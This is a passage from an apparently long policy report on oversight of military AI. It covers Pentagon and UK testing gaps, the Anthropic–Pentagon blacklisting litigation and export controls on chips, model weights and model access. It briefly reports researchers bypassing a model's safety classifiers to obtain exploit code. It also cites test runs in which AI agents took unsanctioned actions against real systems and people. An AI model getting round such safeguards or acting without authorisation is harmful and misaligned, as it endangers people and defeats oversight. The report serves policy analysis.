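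The Defense News headline *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) is fair to the central office. But the services have their own staff for this work, so the vacancies don't mean that seven-tenths of the Pentagon's AI oversight is missing. The count of tasks is also crude, since it counts a finished training guide the same as a finished testing method.

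GAO asked ten of the department's components about one AI use each. Seven expected continuous monitoring of the system's outputs after deployment, and three didn't know whether there would be any. Four hadn't identified operational risks. A Marine Corps respondent reported that the Responsible AI tools weren't available in the classified environment, and an Air Force respondent complained that companies disclosed too little about the data and algorithms behind their proprietary models. GAO warns that ten cases can't represent the whole department, which had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. CDAO officials thought the true number was higher.

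The Marine Corps answer is particularly worrying for frontier models. An intelligence unit that wants to run a language model on secret reports has to use a classified network, and at least one service lacked the tools to check a model there.

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, an office that oversees realistic testing of weapons and other major systems independently of the services that buy them, might catch what the services miss. In May 2025 the defence secretary ordered the office to cut staff and drop any functions the law didn't require. Some of its officials told GAO they feared the services could use a faster purchasing route, the "middle tier of acquisition", to avoid some tests. The office has no formal mandate over that route, according to Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. Congress asked for a report within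 60 days on how the cuts affected testing, but hadn't received one by May 2026.

The Washington Times (2026), citing an earlier GAO study, reported that the Pentagon's research office estimates it knows of only 70% to 80% of the military services' work in several fields, including AI, hypersonics and space technology. The CDAO has been part of that office since August 2025. It previously reported directly to the deputy secretary.

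The United States covers defence in its AI strategy more than any other country does, and it still had these problems. Another chapter on the military wouldn't have filled the seven posts or got the council to meet. Speed is a more likely cause, because the January strategy sets a goal of fast adoption, and some of the people who were supposed to run the council seem to be building tools to speed up adoption.

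### Britain's two sets of testers

In Britain, a civilian institute tests models and the defence ministry checks its own systems. The government founded the institute in 2023 within its science department and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute studies dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, and often tests models before release. It relies on developers' agreement and has no power to order a company to hand over a model or to stop a release.

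Part of the institute's subject is therefore already military, and in 2025 the government announced that the institute would work with the defence ministry's science laboratory. It also publishes some uncomfortable results. In July 2026, according to Schwab and colleagues, it disclosed nineteen cases across ten capability test runs in which AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people. Two developers published similar accounts.

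The institute doesn't inspect how a British headquarters uses a model. That is up to the Ministry of Defence, which has built up its own arrangements:

- It has had an ethics advisory panel since 2021 and five ethical principles since 2022, as the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) describes.
- In 2024 it turned the principles into more detailed directives, known as JSP 936. These cover software in military equipment and in other digital systems, but leave the management of risk to a separate publication, according to the Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*.
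- Each major part of the ministry has appointed a senior officer to oversee compliance, UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI* reports.

On paper, this system is probably fuller than those of many civilian departments. It also covers commercial models. In September 2025 the minister Luke Pollard told Parliament that the ministry's procurement arm used Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service "where appropriate" (Pollard 2025, *Defence Equipment and Support*). He said that the ministry assured all such use under its own AI and security policies, which means that it checks its own use of these models.

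In November 2026 the UK Ministry of Defence disclosed, in reply to a freedom of information request, that it doesn't centrally track the use of AI in policy documents. It leaves individual staff to verify the AI's output, as Thomas (2026) reports in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*. Using a chatbot to tidy up a memo is very different from using AI for targeting, and there's no reason to think that civilian departments keep better records. But if the AI Security Institute found that a model tended to invent quotations, the ministry couldn't look up which of its policy papers had relied on that model.

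A month earlier, *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) had called for mandatory testing of military AI and more transparency about how the forces use it. They wrote after Britain entered two new partnerships, one with Ukraine that lets Britain train military AI on battlefield data and one with the United States on AI and autonomy. *Britain's military AI revolution* (Overton, 2026), from the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, raises similar concerns about secrecy and the forces' reliance on private contractors.

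The value of mandatory testing depends heavily on what the testers examine. Cole and Wilkinson mention an American strike on a school in the Iran war that allegedly relied on out-of-date data. An algorithm reportedly picked the target, and the people checking it missed the error. If that account is right, tests of the underlying model would have found nothing wrong. Testers would have had to examine the whole arrangement, including how often the data was refreshed and how much time the officers had to check the target. The Ministry of Defence is better placed to do that than a civilian institute, so a testing duty should probably fall on the ministry, with outsiders able to see whether it had done the work.

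Cole and Wilkinson also report anxiety in Westminster that Britain depends on American technology with a "kill switch" that someone else could use. The American memorandum guards American forces against the same danger by prohibiting companies from having the power to turn the technology off. This protection doesn't extend to allies, and it doesn't stop the American government from cutting them off.

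### How much civilian oversight there is to miss

Exempting an army from civilian oversight matters less if that oversight is weak. The best available measure of its strength is Schwab and colleagues' mapping of twenty jurisdictions, which include the EU and Britain but not the United States or China. The mapping covers risk assessment, model evaluation, bans on certain uses or capabilities, and the reporting of serious incidents.

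Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have rules in at least three of these areas, but only 22% of the provisions are in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Almost every evaluation body in the sample was set up without the power to act on its findings. If its testers discovered a dangerous capability, they could publish the result or warn a minister but couldn't stop the release. Nearly four times as many bans cover how people use a system as cover what the system can do, and authorities can generally enforce a ban on use only after someone has broken it.

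The 22% figure measures the form of the rules better than their effect, because a vague sentence in a strategy counts as one provision, and so does a duty with a large fine attached. Voluntary testing can also work quite well while developers cooperate, and the British institute's tests have produced useful evidence. But the finding matters here because Schwab and colleagues excluded defence instruments from their data, so military exemptions can't explain why so few of the civilian rules are binding.

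Several weaknesses in military oversight also exist in civilian oversight. Neither Air Force staff nor most hospitals can see inside a proprietary model. The civilian rules in the mapping also don't require anyone to report near misses, so a hospital that caught a model's invented diagnosis in time would have no more obligation to report it than a headquarters that caught an invented unit position. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found that neither the Pentagon nor three civilian agencies required their staff to collect lessons from buying AI, including lessons about testing terms. Ending the separation between civilian and military policy would not fix any of these problems.

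Other gaps do come from separating civilian and military AI policy. American agencies must submit inventories of their AI uses, but the Pentagon is exempt, as GAO notes in a study of generative AI. This is probably one reason the CDAO's officials could give only an incomplete total of 378. In Europe, the AI Office can question a model's maker but can't oversee how a military headquarters uses the model. In Britain, the people who test models and those who test military systems work for different departments, and the Ministry of Defence's public account of its policy doesn't guarantee that they will share findings.

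A strategy that covered defence could address the last of these by having the institute and the ministry exchange test results on any model the armed forces use. This would need no new law and little money, and they may already do it in private. The American inventory exemption and the limits on the AI Office are legal exclusions, so a strategy could only recommend changing them, although a defence ministry could still keep a full inventory for its own use.

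### The case for classified oversight

Some of this oversight has to be secret. If the NSA published its cyber benchmark, developers could train their models to do well or badly on it, and attackers would learn which capabilities the government considers most dangerous. Testers with security clearances can also try a model on real military data or against unpatched vulnerabilities. Companies may reveal more about an unreleased model under the order's confidentiality protections than in public, and officers may be more candid about a failed system if an adversary won't read their report.

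Classified testing can also be more demanding than civilian testing. A civilian institute can measure how well a model summarises public documents, but only testers with access to field reports can check whether it confuses units with similar names.

Outsiders have to trust the testers, who have mixed interests. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, and the June memorandum requires the national security agencies to make the most advanced models available to their staff "without delay". The public has no way to confirm whether the NSA's director judges every model fairly. The Congressional Research Service also warns that a government store of sensitive model details and threat data would be a target for hackers.

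Secrecy also prevents outsiders from telling a working oversight office from one with vacant posts and cancelled meetings. People learned of the Pentagon's vacancies only because GAO, which answers to Congress, had access to the officials and could publish what it found. Its report revealed no targets or test results. Other governments could give an auditor the same access and publish similar basic facts, such as how many models testers examined, how many failed and whether anyone fixed them.

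Secrecy can exclude allies as well as the public. Conner asks whether the American framework prevents developers from sharing their models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain's AI Security Institute might have to wait until release to test American models that the British armed forces already plan to use.

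## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

When the law doesn't settle what an army may do with a commercial AI model, the buyer and the seller have to settle it in the contract. Anthropic and the Pentagon tried to agree on terms from autumn 2025 to early March 2026 and failed. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain under two laws. One federal court has ruled for Anthropic and another against it.

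Google ended an earlier disagreement over military work much more quietly. After staff protested against Project Maven in 2018, it let the contract lapse, and the Pentagon turned to other suppliers. Anthropic, by contrast, wanted to keep the Pentagon as a customer while ruling out two uses.

### What the contract allowed

The fullest account of the facts is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California filed on 27 August. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had a dedicated version, Claude Gov. Anthropic received a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

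Anthropic's usage policy for this work was looser than its policy for ordinary customers. By January 2026 it permitted analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. But it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", roughly the use of weapons that kill without human involvement.

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits, because it couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts or block a forbidden use. Claude Gov did have a monitor that gave prompts a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores and the monitor couldn't intervene. If an officer had broken the policy, the company would probably have heard about it from another contractor or the press, if at all.

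In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued an AI strategy that requires an "any lawful use" term in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

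An "any lawful use" term replaces the supplier's list of forbidden uses with whatever the law forbids at the time. The law on the two disputed uses was less settled than the phrase suggests.

- **Surveillance.** The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Anthropic's view was that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might buy location records from data brokers and have a model combine them into a history of where thousands of people have been. Each step might be legal, though many people would call the result mass surveillance.
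- **Autonomous weapons.** Parnell also said that the Pentagon didn't want weapons that operate without human involvement. No treaty bans them, and the Pentagon's primary policy on them is its own directive, which the defence secretary can rewrite. In June the president told him to issue an updated one, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring thinks the update could radically change the American approach, as it writes in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). A supplier that accepted "any lawful use" in January was in effect agreeing to whatever the next directive would permit.

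### From negotiation to blacklist

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, negotiated mainly with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. They exchanged emails and draft contract terms from December to early March. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons largely because he didn't think Claude was reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could do. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

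When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since they imply that Anthropic is both a danger and indispensable.

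Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on social media. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

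On 2 March, in the memorandum that justified the designation, Michael described Anthropic as a hostile party. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that the 2018 act sends challenges to the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit). The older law has no such provision, so Anthropic could take that part of the case to a trial court in California.

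| | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a national security system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
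| Result | Designation unlawful (27 August) | Designation lawful, by two votes to one (25 September) |

In California, Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that suspended the president's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the designation under the older law. In August she ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims.

Lin's central finding was that the government had punished Anthropic for its public statements. The only analysis behind the designation was a four-page memorandum in which Michael cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason its risk level had risen. Government lawyers argued that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in private. Lin was not persuaded, partly because the same two restrictions had applied for two years and no one at the Pentagon had recorded a security concern.

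She also found that Anthropic's conduct didn't fit section 3252, which covers covert sabotage rather than open insistence on contract terms. And the Pentagon had skipped some of the required steps. Hegseth had to consider less intrusive measures, but nothing in the record described any. The Pentagon's rules call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was still negotiating the contract.

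Lin did not order the Pentagon to keep using Claude. She repeatedly noted that it could choose any supplier and could end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

The D.C. Circuit was more reluctant to intervene from the start, refusing on 8 April to suspend the other designation while the case continued. The judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

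In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld that designation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. The majority held that the 2018 act doesn't require a bad motive, because its definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It accepted that the constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. It also thought any failure to give advance notice was harmless, because Anthropic received the Pentagon's reasons later in March and still failed to change Hegseth's mind.

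The two rulings conflict less than the headlines suggest. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252. The rulings do disagree about motive, perhaps partly because Lin also had to judge the president's ban and the order to contractors. Those announcements contained most of the angry language, and the government offered little defence of the order to contractors.

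Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In the 2018 act, "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and she concluded that it must mean something similarly deceptive. The majority had used broader definitions, taking "manipulate" to mean "skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "decline to grant or allow", according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, supported Anthropic in court.

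Henderson seems to have the better reading of the list. Under the majority's definitions, a supplier that openly enforces an ordinary licence condition could count as a supply chain risk. She wrote that Congress hadn't aimed the law at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. The words "any person" do count against Anthropic's suggestion that the act covers only hostile states and similar actors. But they describe who can pose a risk, and the judges disagreed about what that person has to do.

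On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Morse relies on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive, a fairly small sample. In California, Axios expected the government to appeal Lin's August decision (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). The parties had not settled the D.C. case by mid-November.

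### What each side gets right

The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief for the government in the D.C. case, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that an army planning an operation around a tool has to know that the tool will work. It says a supplier that can withhold or alter a critical technology creates an operational risk even if it does not intend sabotage. The institute adds that decisions about the conduct of war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public.

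Two episodes had worried the Pentagon. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If that was the proposal, it was a bad one, because a commander under attack can't wait for a supplier's approval. In the other episode, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Press reports in the court record link this episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

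The Pentagon claimed that Anthropic might switch Claude off during a battle. Michael called this "reasonably likely" in a court declaration on 17 March, but left the claim out of his next declaration a week later. By the summer the government was offering no evidence that Anthropic could do this. The model doesn't change once it is installed on the Pentagon's systems, and Anthropic has no access to it there.

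The concern about new versions is more serious. Anthropic trains each one, and could in principle train it to refuse certain military tasks or do them badly. The D.C. majority relied on this when it wrote that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Anthropic replies that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every version before anyone uses it, and can decline to install it. This is a good answer if the tests are good, but the gaps in risk assessment that the Government Accountability Office found in October give some reason for doubt.

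But the Pentagon would have the same problem with any supplier. At the hearing in May, Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude is no riskier in this respect than other models of its kind. The remaining concern was that the Pentagon didn't trust Anthropic. If the Pentagon replaced Claude with a rival's model, it would be relying on another company's training instead. Better testing would protect the Pentagon whichever company it chose.

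A supplier may reasonably refuse to sell a product for a job it thinks the product can't do safely. Anthropic knows more than the Pentagon about how Claude fails, so its warning about autonomous weapons deserved some weight as technical advice. Its position on surveillance is more open to challenge, because how far a government may watch its citizens is a political and legal question that a company has no special authority to answer. Anthropic can still decline to take part, as Google did with Maven.

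An open refusal is also easier to plan around than interference. The Pentagon knew about both prohibitions before it bought Claude and could have used a different model for the excluded tasks. Each side was entitled to reject the other's terms, but the Pentagon could have done so without blacklisting Anthropic.

### Effects beyond the Pentagon

The dispute was about military contract terms, but it affected civilian agencies within hours. The General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the government, suspended Claude on its shared AI platform on 27 February. The federal personnel office blocked it the same day. The State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic, and the agency that supervises mortgage finance stopped using the company's products. In early March the National Nuclear Security Administration issued stop-work orders to Anthropic.

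Section 3252 doesn't authorise the defence secretary to exclude a company from other agencies. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that eight agencies outside the Pentagon had issued unlawful orders to stop using Anthropic's products. Five others had taken steps towards doing the same, but the record didn't show that they had reached a final decision.

However, the government didn't consistently treat Anthropic as a threat. According to April news reports in the court record, NASA and the National Security Agency had begun to deploy Mythos, a newer Anthropic model with strong cyber capabilities. The National Security Agency is part of the Pentagon, so one part of the department was apparently installing an Anthropic model while others were under orders to remove Claude. In June, a separate government order under export controls made the company suspend two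 models.

Contractors had to work out what Hegseth's announcement meant for them. Read literally, it barred a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude in its accounts department. The government later conceded that no statute supported such an order, but Hegseth never withdrew it. Several law firms suggested that contractors reconsider their relationships with Anthropic. One Anthropic partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations reported that their members didn't know what to do about products that Claude had helped make.

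More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic about the designation. The company estimated that full enforcement would cost it 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected with the Pentagon, and billions of dollars in 2026. These figures are a forecast by a party to the case, and the March injunction stopped most of the measures before they had run for long. Government lawyers noted that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring, but Lin gave that little weight because her injunction was already in force.

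After the September ruling, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and stop contractors from building Claude into them. Lin's ruling blocks the wider ban, which covered other agencies and contractors' unrelated business. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, reports that by September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI workload off Anthropic. If that figure is right, the Pentagon depended less on a single supplier than its lawyers had implied, at least once it had six months to switch. The figure doesn't show whether the replacements work as well as Claude did.

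Rivals gained business but probably lost bargaining power. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that deal as "safety theater". He had an obvious interest in saying so, and the public can't check the claim without the contract. Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

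The June memorandum on national security AI turned part of the Pentagon's position into general policy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that the government enforces the memorandum's ban on supplier interference through contracts, with termination as the last resort. Termination is a more proportionate penalty than a blacklist, but the government is still using contracts to set rules that it could set through legislation.

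### Whether omission was the cause

American national AI strategy covers defence at length, so leaving defence out can't have caused this dispute. The Pentagon's own AI strategy made a compromise harder. Michael could have accepted two exceptions through ordinary bargaining before 9 January, but accepting them afterwards would have meant departing from the secretary's written policy. His email of 4 March still suggests he thought a deal was possible.

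Missing legislation is a better explanation for the original disagreement. If Congress had defined which kinds of AI surveillance are illegal and set a reliability standard for autonomous weapons, "any lawful use" would have included those limits, and Anthropic could have dropped most of its own. Clear statutes would probably have left the two sides with much less to argue about. They might not have ended the dispute, because Congress could have permitted uses that Anthropic still refused to support, and the Pentagon objected in principle to any supplier setting conditions.

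The political quarrel caused most of the damage. Amodei had offered to help with an orderly handover, and the Pentagon could have let the contract end, as Google's did. Trump instead called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and extended the ban to the whole government. Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* similarly contrasts what the government did with simply winding down the relationship. Even if the D.C. majority is right that the Pentagon excluded Claude over a contract term, that doesn't explain why a mortgage regulator had to stop using it.

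The contractual gap would probably exist in Europe too. Constantin rightly argues that a European company that refused a military use would have to rely on its contract, because the EU's AI Act exempts exclusively military systems. If Mistral objected to something the French army wanted to do with its models, neither the AI Act nor France's national strategy would settle the matter, and adding a defence chapter to the strategy wouldn't either unless it led to a law. Constantin also argues that the company would have no designation to challenge, but this goes too far. The EU's 2009 directive on defence procurement lets a buyer exclude a company that it considers too unreliable on security grounds, and the company can contest the exclusion in a national court.

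## Export controls on chips, model weights and model access

When governments set export controls, they consider a technology's civilian and military uses together, and restrict foreign sales of some civilian products because foreign armies could use them. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls on dual-use products under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Pentagon reviews licence applications along with the State and Energy departments. The State Department runs a separate, stricter regime for weapons.

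### How a product comes to need a licence

American dual-use rules can require a licence in several ways:

- A list-based control applies because of what the item is. BIS publishes a list with technical thresholds, and the destination determines whether an item on it needs a licence.
- An end-use control applies because of who will use the item, or for what. A cheap chip that is on no list still needs a licence if the seller knows it is going to Chinese military intelligence.
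- A "deemed export" can happen without anything leaving the country. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. The rule doesn't apply to permanent residents.
- An "is informed" letter tells one company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers. Public rules often follow.

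The table applies each control to a chip, a set of model weights and a chatbot's reply.

| | Chip (such as Nvidia's H200) | Model weights | Chatbot reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| List-based control | Yes, above certain performance thresholds | On paper from January 2025 to November 2026, never enforced | Only if the text contains listed technical information |
| End-use control | Yes | Probably, if someone sends the file abroad | Disputed |
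| Deemed export | Not for using the chip, but possibly for seeing its design files | Probably, for foreign staff who handle the file | Disputed |
| "Is informed" letter | Yes, Nvidia has received them | Yes, Anthropic received one in June 2026 | The same letter covered access to the model, which is disputed |

Export controls work best on chips, because a chip is a physical object with a serial number and an inspector can visit the building where it is supposed to be. Model weights are harder to control because someone can copy the file and send it abroad, though the developer of a closed model can at least decide who handles it. Access to a model is harder still, because only text crosses the border, such as when an engineer in Toronto asks an American chatbot to summarise a contract and receives the summary.

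### From chips to weights and back

In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and it has extended the controls intermittently since. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the aim as limiting the computing power Chinese companies can get for frontier models, whether for military or civilian purposes.

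BIS extended export controls to model weights in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Its AI Diffusion Rule set up a worldwide licensing system for chips and added an entry to the control list, 4E091, for the weights of certain advanced closed models. The entry used a threshold of 10^26 training operations, the same as California's later law, and exempted open-weight models. Companies generally had until 15 May 2025 to comply, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025).

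Two days before that deadline, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and tell its officials not to enforce it in the meantime, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The announcement ended the rule in practice, and many accounts date its end from that day, but BIS didn't formally remove it until 19 November 2026. The published regulations therefore still had an entry for model weights when Commerce acted against Anthropic in June 2026, although the department had said it wouldn't enforce that entry.

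Commerce also loosened its chip controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published that January, ended the agency's presumption that it would refuse licences to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar or weaker chips to China. BIS now considers each application separately and attaches conditions. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), applicants must submit their customer's procedures for keeping unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. If the customer sells AI as a service, there must also be a commitment not to transfer model weights without disclosing it. BIS could thus control weights and remote access through conditions on chip sales, without deciding whether either is an export.

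The rule of November 2026 uses the same method. Until then, a Chinese company that couldn't buy advanced chips could legally rent time on them in a data centre in Malaysia, for example. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires a licence to send such chips to a data centre if the exporter knows the centre will provide a large amount of computing to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt. Exporters also need a licence to send chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company and the exporter meets reporting conditions.

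### Europe and the Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, is an agreement among 42 states about which arms and dual-use goods they will control. Its members include Russia but not China. Members change the lists by consensus, but each decides for itself which exports to license. The dual-use list exempts software in the public domain, which is partly why the arrangement is poorly suited to open-weight models.

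Part of the argument about Anthropic had already come up over an earlier addition to the list. In 2013 the members agreed to control products connected with "intrusion software", which defeats a computer's defences. Security researchers objected that the wording would also cover the tools and reports that defenders exchange across borders. In 2017 the members added exemptions for disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to attacks. The process was slow, but experts could read the wording and point out its flaws.

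The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation has a common list of controlled items, based largely on Wassenaar and similar agreements, while national authorities issue most of the licences. The EU has limited powers over defence, but it can control these exports under its power over trade. In 2025 it added quantum computers and some chip-making equipment to its list without a Wassenaar consensus. Neither the EU list nor the Wassenaar list appears to have an entry for model weights.

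European authorities have a rough equivalent of the "is informed" letter. They can tell an exporter that an unlisted product needs a licence because it may be for military use, but only if the destination is under an arms embargo. A member state can go further on grounds of public security, and the Commission then publishes the measure. The EU has no general rule on deemed exports, so a Canadian engineer at Mistral's office in Paris could normally work on the company's weights without an export licence, even if the weights were on the control list.

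The regulation does count making software "available in an electronic form" to people outside the EU as an export. That wording could raise the same question about hosted models as the American rules do.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 is very good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the general public. Smaller AI systems called classifiers screen its conversations and block requests that look like hacking, including many that are harmless. The American government and Britain's AI Security Institute both helped test these safeguards before the release.

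Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of the researchers' report.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), he ordered the company not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign employees living in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

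The government and Anthropic gave very different accounts of how serious the problem was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's version, from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that a trusted partner had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards, with results he compared to a working "cyber weapon". By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after it refused.

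Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the vulnerabilities as minor, already known and within reach of other public models. In the company's later tests, every model it tried, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic also disputes that officials gave it a real chance to cooperate. CEPA (2026), a transatlantic policy think tank, reports the company's claim that it had 90 minutes to comply and no technical details.

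Most of the public evidence favours Anthropic. The security expert Katie Moussouris read the research paper and concluded that the controls harmed American cybersecurity. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Commerce never published a technical case. S&P Global (2026) reports that the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July that the order was based on the government's own risk evaluation, not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive.

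Fable 5 has the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5, and only its safeguards keep the general public from using them. Officials could still reasonably have worried about what a better-funded team than Amazon's might get past those safeguards. But the same concern applied on 9 June, when the government knew about the model and, according to a person close to Anthropic, had approved its release.

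Commerce backed down in stages:

- On 26 June Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, together with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Fable 5 stayed off.
- On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day.

In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, work with the government on release standards, and report malicious activity. It also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but interrupts harmless programming work more often. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that Commerce reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement but gave no criteria for doing so. Anthropic seems to have taken the possibility seriously. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), it changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect users' citizenship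 and nationality.

### A military-intelligence rule applied to every foreigner

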